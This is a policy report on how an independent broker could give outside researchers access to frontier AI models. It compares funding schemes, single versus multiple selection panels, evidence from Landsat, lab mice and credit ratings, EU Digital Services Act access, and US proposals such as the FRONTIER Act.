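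Training compute tracks the size of a model better than revenue does, and the EU's AI Act already uses it to help identify the models that need extra checks. But a developer might do one enormous training run this year and none the next, so its levy would vary sharply from year to year. Outsiders can also only estimate how much compute a company used. A charge on training would also encourage developers to get the same abilities by other means, such as using more compute to run a smaller model each time it answers, so the broker might collect less money even though the models were just as dangerous.

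Charging by the number of models would match the broker's work fairly well, since each new model needs its own accounts and security checks. But a developer could pay less by giving successive versions the same name. A flat charge per model would also hurt a start-up with one modest model far more than a large company with three powerful ones.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, need separate treatment. Researchers can already study their internals without asking the developer, so a broker has much less to do. Under a compute charge, a company that gives its model away would still pay the same rate as one that keeps its model secret. A charge per model would leave it unclear whether someone who retrains a downloaded model for a new purpose owes money for the result. A revenue charge mostly avoids both problems, although a rich company that published its weights to win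 customers for its other products might pay less than it should.

Revenue therefore looks like the best basis for a levy, with an exemption for small developers. Britain's Economic Crime Levy already charges businesses by revenue band. In the year to March 2025, the 151 smallest gambling operators paid nothing, according to the Gambling Commission's *Trust Statement 2024 to 2025*. Bands are simple, but they create sudden jumps in what businesses owe. Under planned changes described by the Gambling Commission, a business whose UK revenue passes £500 million would see its charge rise from £36,000 to £500,000. A levy charged only on revenue above a threshold would exempt small developers without creating such a jump.

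### A worked budget

The figures in this example are invented. A broker costs $60 million a year, and four developers, A, B, C and D, earn all the industry's revenue. If they split the cost in proportion to revenue, A pays $24 million. The last column shows what the others would pay if A stopped paying and they covered its share.

| Developer | Share of revenue | Normal payment | Payment without A |
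|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $24 million | $0 |
| B | 30% | $18 million | $30 million |
| C | 20% | $12 million | $20 million |
| D | 10% | $6 million | $10 million |

Suppose first that the payments are voluntary gifts. When A stops, the broker loses $24 million, or 40% of its budget, and can't do anything about it. The other three could fill the gap, but each would have to give two-thirds more, and each would prefer that the other two paid. They would also see that A left without penalty. The broker would probably start dismissing staff within months.

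Now suppose that developers pay a user fee of $1 million for each study the broker arranges on their models. In a normal year they request 60 studies, 24 of them on A's models. When A stops requesting studies, the broker loses $24 million in fees. If each study costs the broker $400,000 in computing and staff time and its other costs are fixed, it saves $9.6 million by running fewer studies and is short by $14.4 million. To break even, it would have to charge the other developers $1.4 million per study, and some of them might then request fewer. The public would also lose every study of the largest developer's models, which may be the studies it most needs.

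With a levy, A still owes the $24 million even if it refuses to pay. If the broker has a reserve of $60 million, enough to cover its whole budget for one year, it can replace A's share for two and a half years without cutting anything or charging the others more. If A then loses in court, it has to pay what it owes with interest, and the broker can refill the reserve.

A reserve that large would be unusual. The FDA's program for animal drugs must keep 12 to 18 weeks of spending in reserve in fiscal 2027, according to FDA's *Animal Drug User Fee Rates and Payment Procedures for Fiscal Year 2027*. Twelve weeks of this broker's spending would be about $14 million, which would replace A's share for only seven months. To save the full $60 million, the broker would have to charge the developers 20% more for five years.

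Even a full year's reserve might run out before a dispute with a determined opponent ends. The dispute over the EU's fees for 2023 was still unresolved in August 2026, more than two and a half years after they were due. The Commission didn't need a large reserve because the platforms paid the fees before contesting them. Requiring payment first would protect a broker better than any sum it could save, and would let it keep a smaller reserve.

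The levy wouldn't help if A went bankrupt or moved its business outside the law's jurisdiction. The legislature could then let the broker charge A's share to the others, as the EU does when one platform reaches its cap. D's bill would rise from $6 million to $10 million through no fault of its own, so it would be fairer to phase in the increase and use the reserve in the meantime.

### Charging researchers

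A broker could also charge the researchers who use it, as ICPSR now charges those who use its computers to access Meta's data. The argument for a fee is that people use a free service carelessly. A team that paid nothing might, for example, ask for six months of access to a model's activations when it needed only two.

But a drug company pays the FDA $4.6 million because it hopes to earn far more by selling the drug, while the four researchers who want to test whether a model deceives its testers will get a paper and perhaps a better chance of a job. In the invented budget, a study costs the broker an average of $1 million, so even a 5% charge would be $50,000.

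A well-funded American laboratory could include the charge in its next grant application. A team at a small college or a university in Kenya often has no grant, and needs early results to win one. The charge would therefore select researchers by their existing funding before anyone had looked at their ideas. It would also push poorer teams towards whoever would pay for them, most likely developers and donors close to those developers.

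Exemptions would help somewhat. The FDA can waive the fee for a small company's first drug application, and it charges small makers of medical devices a quarter of the normal fee for their largest applications. A broker could do the same for poor universities, but it would lose income on every exempt team, so its staff would have a reason to prefer teams that could pay. They would also need to decide who was poor enough to qualify, which is difficult when a rich university has a department with little money.

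The income from charging research teams hardly justifies the trouble. If 40 teams a year each paid $5,000, the broker would collect $200,000, or a third of 1% of its budget. Reviewers can prevent waste more easily by asking why a team needs six months. The broker could still charge companies that use its access to sell testing services, since they can pass the cost on to their customers.

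## One gatekeeper or several: what happens to the range of research

Even when access is free, a team can lose its place because the broker's reviewers dislike its idea. If there is only one broker, the team has nowhere else to apply. Several brokers would give it another chance, but would also let developers choose which broker to deal with.

### The case for one broker

Five developers and four brokers would have to negotiate 20 agreements. A single broker would reduce that to five, and researchers would have only one set of forms to learn. One broker could also afford better engineers than four small ones competing for the same few people.

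Security is a stronger reason to limit the number of brokers. Four brokers would probably need four secure sites, and a thief who wanted a helpful-only model would only have to break into the least secure one. Knowing this, developers might give every broker only as much access as they would trust the least careful one with.

A single broker would also have more bargaining power. A developer that refused to deal with it would shut out every researcher who depends on it, and would have to explain this to the public. With four brokers, a developer could refuse the most demanding one, supply the most accommodating one, and still say it supports independent research.

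### The case for several

If there is only one broker, anyone who captures it controls most outside research on closed models. A second source gives researchers an alternative, as it did in cryptography, where Leonard Adleman didn't have to rely on the NSA for money because the NSF could also fund his work.

Honest, competent reviewers also have different tastes. A panel of engineers might think that the four researchers' study of deception relies too much on cleverly worded prompts, while a panel with psychologists on it might find those prompts the most interesting part. If the engineers ran the only broker, nobody would do studies of this kind.

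A good but unusual study is more likely to be approved if its team can apply to more than one panel. Suppose, for illustration, that each panel has a 30% chance of approving it. If the team can try three panels that judge independently, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Real panels would draw on the same small field and often agree, so the gain would be smaller. Places are also limited, so a study that gets in on its third attempt takes a place from another. Having several brokers would therefore change the mix of research more than the amount.

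The same arithmetic applies to dangerous applicants. If each broker misses a spy 5% of the time, a spy who can try three of them will get access about 14% of the time. Second opinions, though useful for judging ideas, therefore add risk when reviewers are deciding whom to trust with a dangerous model.

### What happened when access became easier

No experiment has compared one AI broker with several. But economists have measured what happened in other sciences when data or materials became easier to get, including whether newcomers studied different things.

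#### Satellite images

NASA's Landsat satellites have photographed the Earth since 1972. In 1985 the US government handed the program to a private operator, which charged $4,400 an image and barred buyers from sharing the images. The government took the program back in 1995, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images for free. A typical study needed at least six images, so the cost of its images fell from about $26,400 to $15,000, or less if a colleague already had some of them.

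Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, collected about 24,000 publications that used or mentioned Landsat. To separate the effect of access from the general growth of science, they compared parts of the world that had many good images by 1985 with parts that had few because of clouds and technical faults. Cheaper access should have helped research on the well-photographed areas more. They found that the number of articles on those areas roughly tripled compared with the others, though from a low base, since the average area, about 115 miles across, appeared in only 0.15 articles a year.

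Much of the growth came from universities ranked between 50th and 200th in the world and from poorer countries. Authors who hadn't used Landsat when its images were expensive introduced 3,982 new study locations, compared with 1,965 for established users. They were 15% more likely to introduce one after allowing for the number of papers each group wrote. Newcomers also tended to study places near home. One Chinese team used the images to study a freshwater snail that spreads disease in Sichuan, a subject that scientists in Maryland might never have proposed.

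The evidence that access caused more research is fairly good, and the result held when Nagaraj and colleagues left out China. The evidence on variety is weaker, and they call their estimates for study locations descriptive, not causal. Any growing field gains new people over ten years, and some of them would have brought new subjects even at the old price. The price and the sharing rules also changed together, so nobody can tell which mattered more. The images weren't free until 2008, when downloads rose substantially, according to *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy*.

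#### Laboratory mice

Medical researchers use mice with altered genes to study diseases such as cancer. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of making these mice, known as Cre-lox and Onco. It demanded costly licences and yearly progress reports, even from universities. In 1998 and 1999 it agreed with the US National Institutes of Health to let academics use the mice if they filled out a one-page form and paid a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). The nonprofit Jackson Laboratory distributed the mice.

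In *Of Mice and Academics* (2009), Murray, Aghion and colleagues tracked citations to the articles that first described 2,171 engineered or naturally mutated mice. Researchers who later use a mouse normally cite its original article. The agreements covered 130 of the mice, and the rest served as a comparison group. After the agreements, yearly citations to the articles on those 130 mice rose by about 30% relative to the others.

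Most of the increase came from newcomers. Citations by senior scientists who hadn't cited a given mouse before rose by 38%. Citations by those who had cited it before rose by 13%, which was too small to distinguish from chance. The number of new keywords, a rough sign of new subjects, rose by 26%, while the number of old ones didn't rise.

The terms of access also affected what kind of research was done. Scientists could already get Onco mice informally, but DuPont's licence made it risky to use them for anything close to a product. When the company relaxed those terms, citations in applied journals rose by 57%. Cre-lox mice had been hard to get, and when they became available, basic research increased. An AI broker could therefore influence research through its conditions even if it admitted everyone. A long prepublication review, for example, would probably discourage studies whose results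 are useful for only a few months.

The main weakness is the small number of affected mice, only 28 of which were Cre-lox. Results Aghion presented in *Économie de la science* (2016) also show that the effect was gradual. When the economists gave the affected mice their own time trend, the immediate rise in citations shrank to about 15%, with further growth of about 5% a year.

The argument on DuPont's side was that inventors need patents to make their work worthwhile. But in the published version of the study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) found that scientists didn't create fewer new mice after the agreements. AI developers might similarly argue that outside access would weaken their incentive to build models. The mouse finding is only weak evidence against this, because academics who make mice want citations, while companies that build models want revenue.

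#### Cells from a trusted collection

A biological resource center collects cells and microbes, checks that they are what their labels claim, and sends them to any qualified laboratory. An AI broker's work would be more like this than like selling satellite images. Without such a center, scientists have to ask one another for samples, and they may not want to help a rival who could prove them wrong. The samples may also be bad. In the 1970s researchers discovered that HeLa, a vigorous line of cancer cells, had contaminated dozens of other widely used lines, which cast doubt on years of work.

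A simple comparison would exaggerate the value of these centers, because they tend to collect materials that are already important. Furman and Stern (2010), in *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, avoided this problem by studying three collections that moved to the largest American center for reasons unrelated to their importance. One moved because the scientist who ran it changed jobs, and the other two because their institutions were short of money. They compared citations to 108 articles linked to these materials, before and after the move, with citations to 108 similar articles.

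Moving the materials to a trusted intermediary increased citations by between 57% and 135%, depending on the method. The number of institutions citing an article for the first time rose by 98%. Other scientists could already get these materials before the move, so the increase suggests that a trusted intermediary does more than permit access. The move seems to have helped ambitious work most, since citations from articles that crossed several fields more than doubled, while those from single-field articles fell slightly.

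However, 108 articles from one center is a small sample, and most of the materials moved in the early 1980s, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the move from other changes in those years. A listing in the center's catalogue might also have led scientists to cite one article instead of another without doing any new research. Furman and Stern checked for this and found that citations to closely related articles by the same authors also rose, which makes such switching unlikely.

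The center also kept materials with no obvious use, such as a microbe it received in the late 1960s from a hot spring in Yellowstone. More than 15 years later, Kary Mullis used it to develop a method of copying DNA, for which he won a Nobel Prize. Furman and Stern point out that commercial collections tend to choose materials that are cheap to store and likely to sell soon. An AI broker that kept only the models in greatest demand would make the same mistake.

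#### Why these studies don't settle the question

One organisation distributed the mice after the agreements, and one centre distributed the cells. A single gatekeeper can evidently support a wide range of research if it gives nearly everyone access. Landsat differs a little because after 1995 any scientist who had bought an image could give it away, so newcomers didn't depend entirely on the official seller.

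A single AI broker could give black-box access to nearly everyone who applied, using a one-page form and a basic check, because another thousand prompts cost little. It couldn't do this for activations or helpful-only models, which take engineers' time to provide and could do harm if misused. The choice between one broker and several matters mainly for this deeper access, because a broker has to turn away good applicants who ask for it.

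### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

In the European Union, researchers can apply for platform data in many places, but one body usually decides. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data that large platforms don't publish. The same law makes those platforms pay for their own supervision. Researchers have been able to apply since 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect.

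Each EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. Suppose a sociologist in Berlin wants to know whether TikTok's recommendations lead teenagers to videos about self-harm. She can apply to the coordinator in Ireland, where TikTok has its EU base, or to the German one. If she chooses the German coordinator, it makes a first assessment and sends the application to Ireland. The Irish coordinator must consider that assessment, but it makes the final decision.

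She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who is paying for the study. She must also show that she needs the data and can keep it safe, and that the study concerns "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to minors or elections. She must promise to publish her results free of charge. The coordinator has about 80 working days, or roughly four months, to decide. If it approves, it sends TikTok a formal request with a deadline.

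TikTok can't turn her down for asking a question it dislikes. It has 15 days to ask the coordinator to change the request, and it can do so only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that providing the data would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also suggest another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the purpose. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide.

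The law requires the platform to object within a time limit and give a reason, and it leaves the decision to somebody else. Facebook gave Social Science One no such protections. Platforms can still object on the broad ground of trade secrets, and a coordinator without good engineers may find it difficult to judge such a claim. But a platform that refuses without following this process risks a fine. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data, which a separate part of the same article covers.

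The weak point is the dependence on Ireland. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X all have their EU bases there, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides most requests about the best-known platforms. Nothing suggests that the regulator favours the companies, though Ireland's government relies heavily on taxes from large American technology firms. A backlog or an unusually cautious reading of the law in Dublin would affect researchers in all 27 EU countries.

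The German coordinator's assessment gives the sociologist a second opinion, but Germany can't approve the study if Ireland refuses her. Still, a refusal after a favourable assessment would put two public authorities in open disagreement, and she could use the German assessment in an appeal. An AI broker could easily copy this by letting a researcher's national science agency send an opinion with the application.

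The article may soon apply to an AI developer, because ChatGPT now counts as a very large search engine. Researchers could then ask for data on topics such as how ChatGPT answers questions about elections. They probably could not use the article to run experiments on a model's activations, because it gives them access to data rather than to the model itself. It probably would not cover unreleased models at all.

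### Competing for the wrong customer

The credit rating industry shows how competition can go wrong. A rating agency judges how likely a company is to repay its debts, and investors and regulators rely on its ratings. But the company issuing the debt usually pays for the rating, and a better rating lets it borrow more cheaply. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business for decades, and many policymakers thought more competition would improve ratings.

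Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested this using the expansion of a third agency, Fitch. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn compared how the two older agencies' ratings changed in different industries.

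Where Fitch gained more market share, the older agencies' ratings became more generous, matched bond prices less closely and predicted default less accurately. In one calculation for industries where Fitch had a small share, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe. Where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely. One possible reason is that competition reduces the future profit an agency expects from a good reputation, which gives it less reason to protect that reputation.

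Fitch didn't enter industries at random, though, and might have grown fastest where ratings were already changing for some other reason. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule this out, partly by predicting Fitch's growth from its market share in 1995, and still found the same pattern. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) adjusted for hidden differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings.

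According to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, which covers 2000 to 2016, the two largest agencies gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. Pressure from regulators also weakened the tendency to inflate ratings. So competition doesn't always lower standards, and its effect seems to depend on which competitor gains market share and how much pressure regulators apply.

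This danger still matters for AI. Some proposals would have governments license several private organisations to verify AI systems and let each developer choose one. These organisations would have to please developers to get work, just as rating agencies have to please borrowers. A government could withdraw the licence of an organisation that was too lenient, but only if it noticed the leniency. When factories in Gujarat chose their own auditors, a similar threat did little to keep the auditors honest.

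Brokers compete differently depending on whether researchers or developers choose between them, even if the number of brokers is the same. Researchers are drawn to a broker that answers quickly, explains its refusals and bargains hard for the access they need. If developers choose which broker to supply, a broker can attract them by approving few awkward studies and allowing long reviews of drafts. Meta's move from ICPSR to CASD shows how easily a company can switch brokers.

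Brokers competing for researchers could attract applicants by checking them less carefully. A broker whose budget depended on the number of studies it arranged would be tempted to shorten security inspections, which research teams dislike.

### One security standard, several selection panels

A sensible compromise would separate security from the choice of studies. A single security office would check people and computers, run the secure systems and hold the agreements with developers. Several panels, each with its own reviewers and a fixed share of the places, would choose the studies. The panels could compete for good proposals, but not by lowering the security standard or pleasing developers.

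Suppose there is room for 60 studies a year and three panels have 20 places each. Universities appoint the first panel, a public research agency the second, and a group of foreign science academies the third. The team studying deception applies to the universities' panel, which ranks its proposal 25th, so it misses out. The team revises the proposal and sends it to the agency's panel, which ranks it 12th. The security office then checks the four researchers and arranges their access.

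If the office had found that one of them had an undisclosed military post, its decision would have barred him from all three panels. A rejection on scientific grounds would apply only to the panel that made it. The other panels wouldn't need to know about it, and a reviewer who hears that colleagues have already turned down a proposal is likely to read it less generously.

The agreements would have to stop developers from favoring some panels over others. Each developer would give every approved study the same models and depth of access, whichever panel had chosen it. The security office could pass studies on without naming the panel, so that a developer couldn't delay studies from a panel it disliked. The law or the charter would also have to fix each panel's share of the money, because a panel that developers could reward would soon have a reason to please them, as rating agencies do with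 the issuers who pay them.

The biggest risk is that the security office would hold the single veto that the panels were supposed to prevent. It could block an embarrassing study by calling it dangerous, and no panel could overrule it. Its staff should judge only whether a team can safely handle a particular kind of access. If they think the subject is too dangerous, they should have to persuade an independent appeals panel. The office should also publish how many of each selection panel's studies it has blocked, since a high number for one panel would be a warning sign.

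Three panels would also need many reviewers. The Hubble institute can find about 200 for a yearly round, but far fewer people understand the internals of frontier models, and most of them have ties to a developer. If the same 30 experts sat on every panel, a refused team would be asking the same people again. Some reviewers would have to come from neighbouring fields such as computer security, psychology and statistics. These reviewers might also bring the different tastes that several panels are meant to provide.

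A new broker with 40 applications a year could start with two panels that have different members and different appointing bodies. A team refused by one panel could try the other once, and the broker could add a third panel when the number of applications justified it. Teams should apply to one panel at a time, because otherwise they would all apply to both and double the reviewers' work.

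## How proposed AI access bodies would be governed and funded

Since 2025, think tanks and members of Congress have proposed several arrangements for outside scrutiny of AI developers. Most would match evaluators with developers, rather than researchers with models as a broker would. The proposals' terms on funding and control are still relevant to designing a broker, because a broker raises the same questions and Congress may act on one of these proposals first.

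### The main proposals

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, a September 2026 memo from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, calls for a new federal body. It would accredit private auditors, pay them with fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit.

In July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press that developers, rather than the government, pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit. The fund would choose and pay the assessors.

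The think tank RUSI, with support from Google, took a different approach and didn't propose a new institution. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports the conclusions of a taskforce that consulted 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers. It lists the security risks of letting outsiders work with a closed model and suggests precautions against each, such as logins that expire automatically.

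The most detailed proposal in the U.S. Congress is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Those that have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their frameworks are good enough.

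The bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. It will lapse in January if Congress hasn't passed it by then. It covers one part of the Great American AI Act, a broader discussion draft that the same two members released in June, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* explains. Under that draft, the government's AI testing center would have licensed the verifiers, according to *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* by Fathom, a group that campaigns for such licenses.

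Other legislators have taken up the idea. In the Senate, the VET AI Act defines outside assurance as an "independent and impartial" evaluation, according to congress.wiki. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists two Virginia bills on independent verifiers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes a "growing chorus" of calls for independent assessment.

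### Few places for university researchers

The clearinghouse and the common fund would allocate evaluators to developers. The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators and let developers choose among them. The four researchers who want to study deception could not apply for access to a model through any of these proposals. Hurel and colleagues considered independent researchers as well as evaluation companies, but their framework covers how to make access safe and leaves others to decide who gets it.

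Fewer proposals would allocate models to researchers. These include the bill to put the National AI Research Resource into law and the Stanford proposal for a review board, which would leave the final decision to the developer.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier could subcontract part of an assessment to specialists, so the deception team might get access by being hired to test for deception. The team would have to accept the verifier's confidentiality duties, and the verifier would remain responsible for the report. The team would also need to find a verifier that wanted its particular study, so this route would suit a specialist evaluator better than academics with their own question.

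### Who would appoint the people in charge

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint an Under Secretary for AI Security, who would write the licensing rules and grant or revoke licences. The bill doesn't require the Senate to approve the appointment. Expert panels could advise on licences but not decide them.

This gives the Under Secretary, a political appointee, a lot of power. The largest developers would not have to hire a verifier until the Under Secretary had licensed at least one with room for new clients, and they would then have a year to do it. An Under Secretary who disliked the scheme could delay this requirement indefinitely by finding fault with every applicant. The yearly audits would still go ahead, but the auditors would only check whether a company follows its own rules, so they couldn't object if those rules were weak.

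The Federation of American Scientists' memo is more concerned with political interference. It argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, so private auditors should do the testing while a federal clearinghouse oversees them. This would keep officials out of the daily work, but a president who controlled the clearinghouse could still influence which auditors it accredited and where it sent them.

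Koivula and Tlaie would avoid this risk by using a nonprofit advised by both industry and civil society, but they don't say who would appoint its board. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, should bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. Whoever founds a nonprofit usually writes its rules and picks its first directors, so the developers could have a lot of influence before the fund hired any assessors.

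### Who would pay

Koivula and Tlaie offer the clearest funding formula, in which each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company and compare it to what a large American company pays for its financial audit. Even $50 million is a quarter of what Anthropic expects to invest in embedded evaluation in an average year, but several such contributions could support many small evaluators.

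Capital spending is an awkward basis for the charge because some developers rent much of their computing. A company that built a $40 billion data center would owe $20 million, while a rival that rented the same computers from a cloud company might owe almost nothing unless the fund also counted rent. The contributions would also be voluntary.

The clearinghouse's opt-in fee has a similar weakness. Developers might still opt in if customers or insurers came to expect an independent audit, but those with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to stay out.

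The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire a verifier and presumably pay for it. For the yearly audits, the bill bars any payment that depends on the result and any financial interest between the company and its auditor. It has no such explicit rules for licensed verifiers. Applicants for a licence would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, but the Under Secretary would have to define independence in regulations.

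Even the explicit rules may be too narrow. Accenture's other business with Anthropic may not count as a "financial interest", so Accenture might still be allowed to do the yearly audit.

### Who would choose the evaluator

The clearinghouse and the common fund would take this choice away from the developer. Koivula and Tlaie would also replace, after a set period, any assessor who works with a single company. These are sensible precautions given what happened when factories in Gujarat chose their own auditors.

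The FRONTIER Act's supporters prefer competition between licensed verifiers. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the act the most promising legislative proposal so far for frontier AI, partly because verifiers could adapt their methods as the technology changed. Fathom argues that the threat of losing a licence would keep verifiers accountable.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier had approved models whose catastrophic risks were not controlled well enough. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored, so it would have a good reason to put its doubts in writing.

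However, the bill's standard lets verifiers be lenient. A company's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. One verifier might expect large medical benefits from a model and approve it, while another rejected it, and neither would clearly have broken the rules. Developers would be free to hire the first. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the main penalty they would face is losing their licence.

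The Under Secretary could order a new assessment to check an earlier one, much as the colleges re-checked pollution readings in Gujarat. But the bill doesn't require a set number of these checks. If one in five assessments had to be partly repeated by a different verifier, chosen by lottery, it would be riskier for verifiers to favor the client.

| Proposal | Who appoints or oversees | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluators or researchers |
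|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | The federal government | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse |
| Tech Policy Press fund | A nonprofit; the plan doesn't say who appoints its board | Developers, with extra money from donors | The fund |
| RUSI taskforce's framework | No new body | No payer named | Developers, through contracts with evaluators |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audits | The developer hires the auditor | The developer | The developer |
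| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers | An Under Secretary whom the Commerce Secretary appoints | The developer, presumably | The developer, from a list of licensed verifiers |
| National AI Research Resource, as its pilot works | The National Science Foundation | Congress, with donated credits from companies | The National Science Foundation |

### Publication and appeals

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed rules on publication. A verifier would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer therefore couldn't ask for changes before the government saw the report. Within 30 days, the developer would have to publish a summary and a copy of the report, with any redactions.

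A company could redact whatever was reasonably necessary to protect its trade secrets, computer security or methods of preventing risks. It could also redact for public safety, national security and privacy. It would have to describe and justify its redactions. The Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could challenge them, and the Under Secretary would rule on any challenge within 30 days.

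The verifier isn't among those who can challenge a redaction, although it knows best what the missing passage says. The bill also doesn't give it the right METR had at Anthropic to tell readers whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. Journalists couldn't get the full report through a freedom of information request, because the bill exempts it. If the Under Secretary were friendly to the industry, an excessive redaction could easily stay in place.

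Hurel and colleagues leave the terms of publication largely to contracts. They recommend responsible disclosure agreements that would require an evaluator who discovered a dangerous ability in a model to tell the developer within a fixed number of hours. The agreements would also need to set a date after which the evaluator could publish.

Under one proposed security measure, the developer would review evaluators' query patterns for signs that somebody was trying to reconstruct the model. The developer might then learn the evaluators' private test questions, which could weaken the tests. A broker could do this review instead and tell the developer only if it found something suspicious.

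Koivula and Tlaie propose no rule about who could block publication, but they want a protected channel through which assessors could report interference. Neither their proposal nor RUSI's chapter on governance specifies who would hear appeals. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could appeal against an emergency order to stop using a model, first at a hearing and then in court. An organisation denied a verifier's licence would have no special right of appeal, though it might be able to sue under general administrative law.

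### What the proposals leave blank

The FRONTIER Act appropriates no money. Its fees would cover only the cost of keeping a register of developers, so Congress would have to separately fund the officials who license verifiers and read their reports. Koivula and Tlaie propose a rate of payment, but neither they nor the bill's sponsors provide for a reserve.

University researchers have no guaranteed seats in the fund or on the bill's expert panels. Koivula and Tlaie would consult academics about the standards for assessors, which would give academics some influence over methods but no vote on which assessments to fund. This matters because evaluators and academics often want different things. An evaluator has to decide by a deadline whether a company's precautions are adequate, while an academic may want two years to find out why a model deceives people.

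The bill's subject is also narrow. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A study of whether chatbots worsen teenagers' depression would fall outside that definition. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that most affect people. Catastrophes deserve special attention, but a broker limited to them would have to reject much of the research that academics want to do.

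#### Security objections

The FRONTIER Act puts some limits on the government's power to restrict AI models. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days based on a preliminary judgment that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A longer order would need written reasons and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on new findings. No other official, including the president, could restrict a model's development, release or internal use on that ground. These terms would have given Anthropic much clearer rights than it had when the Commerce Department cut off access to Fable 5 in June.

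The four researchers would gain much less. Under the bill, giving someone a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it. So if an official privately asked a developer to keep the team out, the request probably wouldn't count as restricting deployment, and the limits might not apply. An official could also avoid the limits by citing a different danger, such as espionage. Only the developer could demand a hearing, so the researchers would depend on a company that might not want them there.

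#### When a developer refuses

A large developer that refused to give its licensed verifier the necessary access could face a fine of up to $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year. The richest companies could afford that for a while, but the US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general could also ask a court to order the company to comply. Letting the states sue is a useful protection because a company couldn't avoid a lawsuit just by being on good terms with the administration.

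Neither the common fund nor the RUSI framework has anything comparable. Koivula and Tlaie say that assessors need enough access and that somebody should punish companies that retaliate, but a nonprofit couldn't do much to a company that refused to cooperate. Hurel and colleagues rely on contracts, which help only after a developer has agreed to grant access.

The FRONTIER Act could make it harder for a state to fill this gap, because it would override state laws that require developers to give outsiders access to their models to evaluate catastrophic risk. California could still set up a broker that relied on voluntary agreements, or require access for research on chatbots and children, since the bill doesn't override laws that protect minors. But the state probably couldn't force a developer to let the deception team examine a model that might help cause a catastrophe.

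Congress could fix much of this with a fairly short amendment extending the duty to provide access, and the fines for refusing, to cover requests from researchers whom an independent broker has approved. The sponsors would then have to say who appoints the broker's board and where its money comes from.
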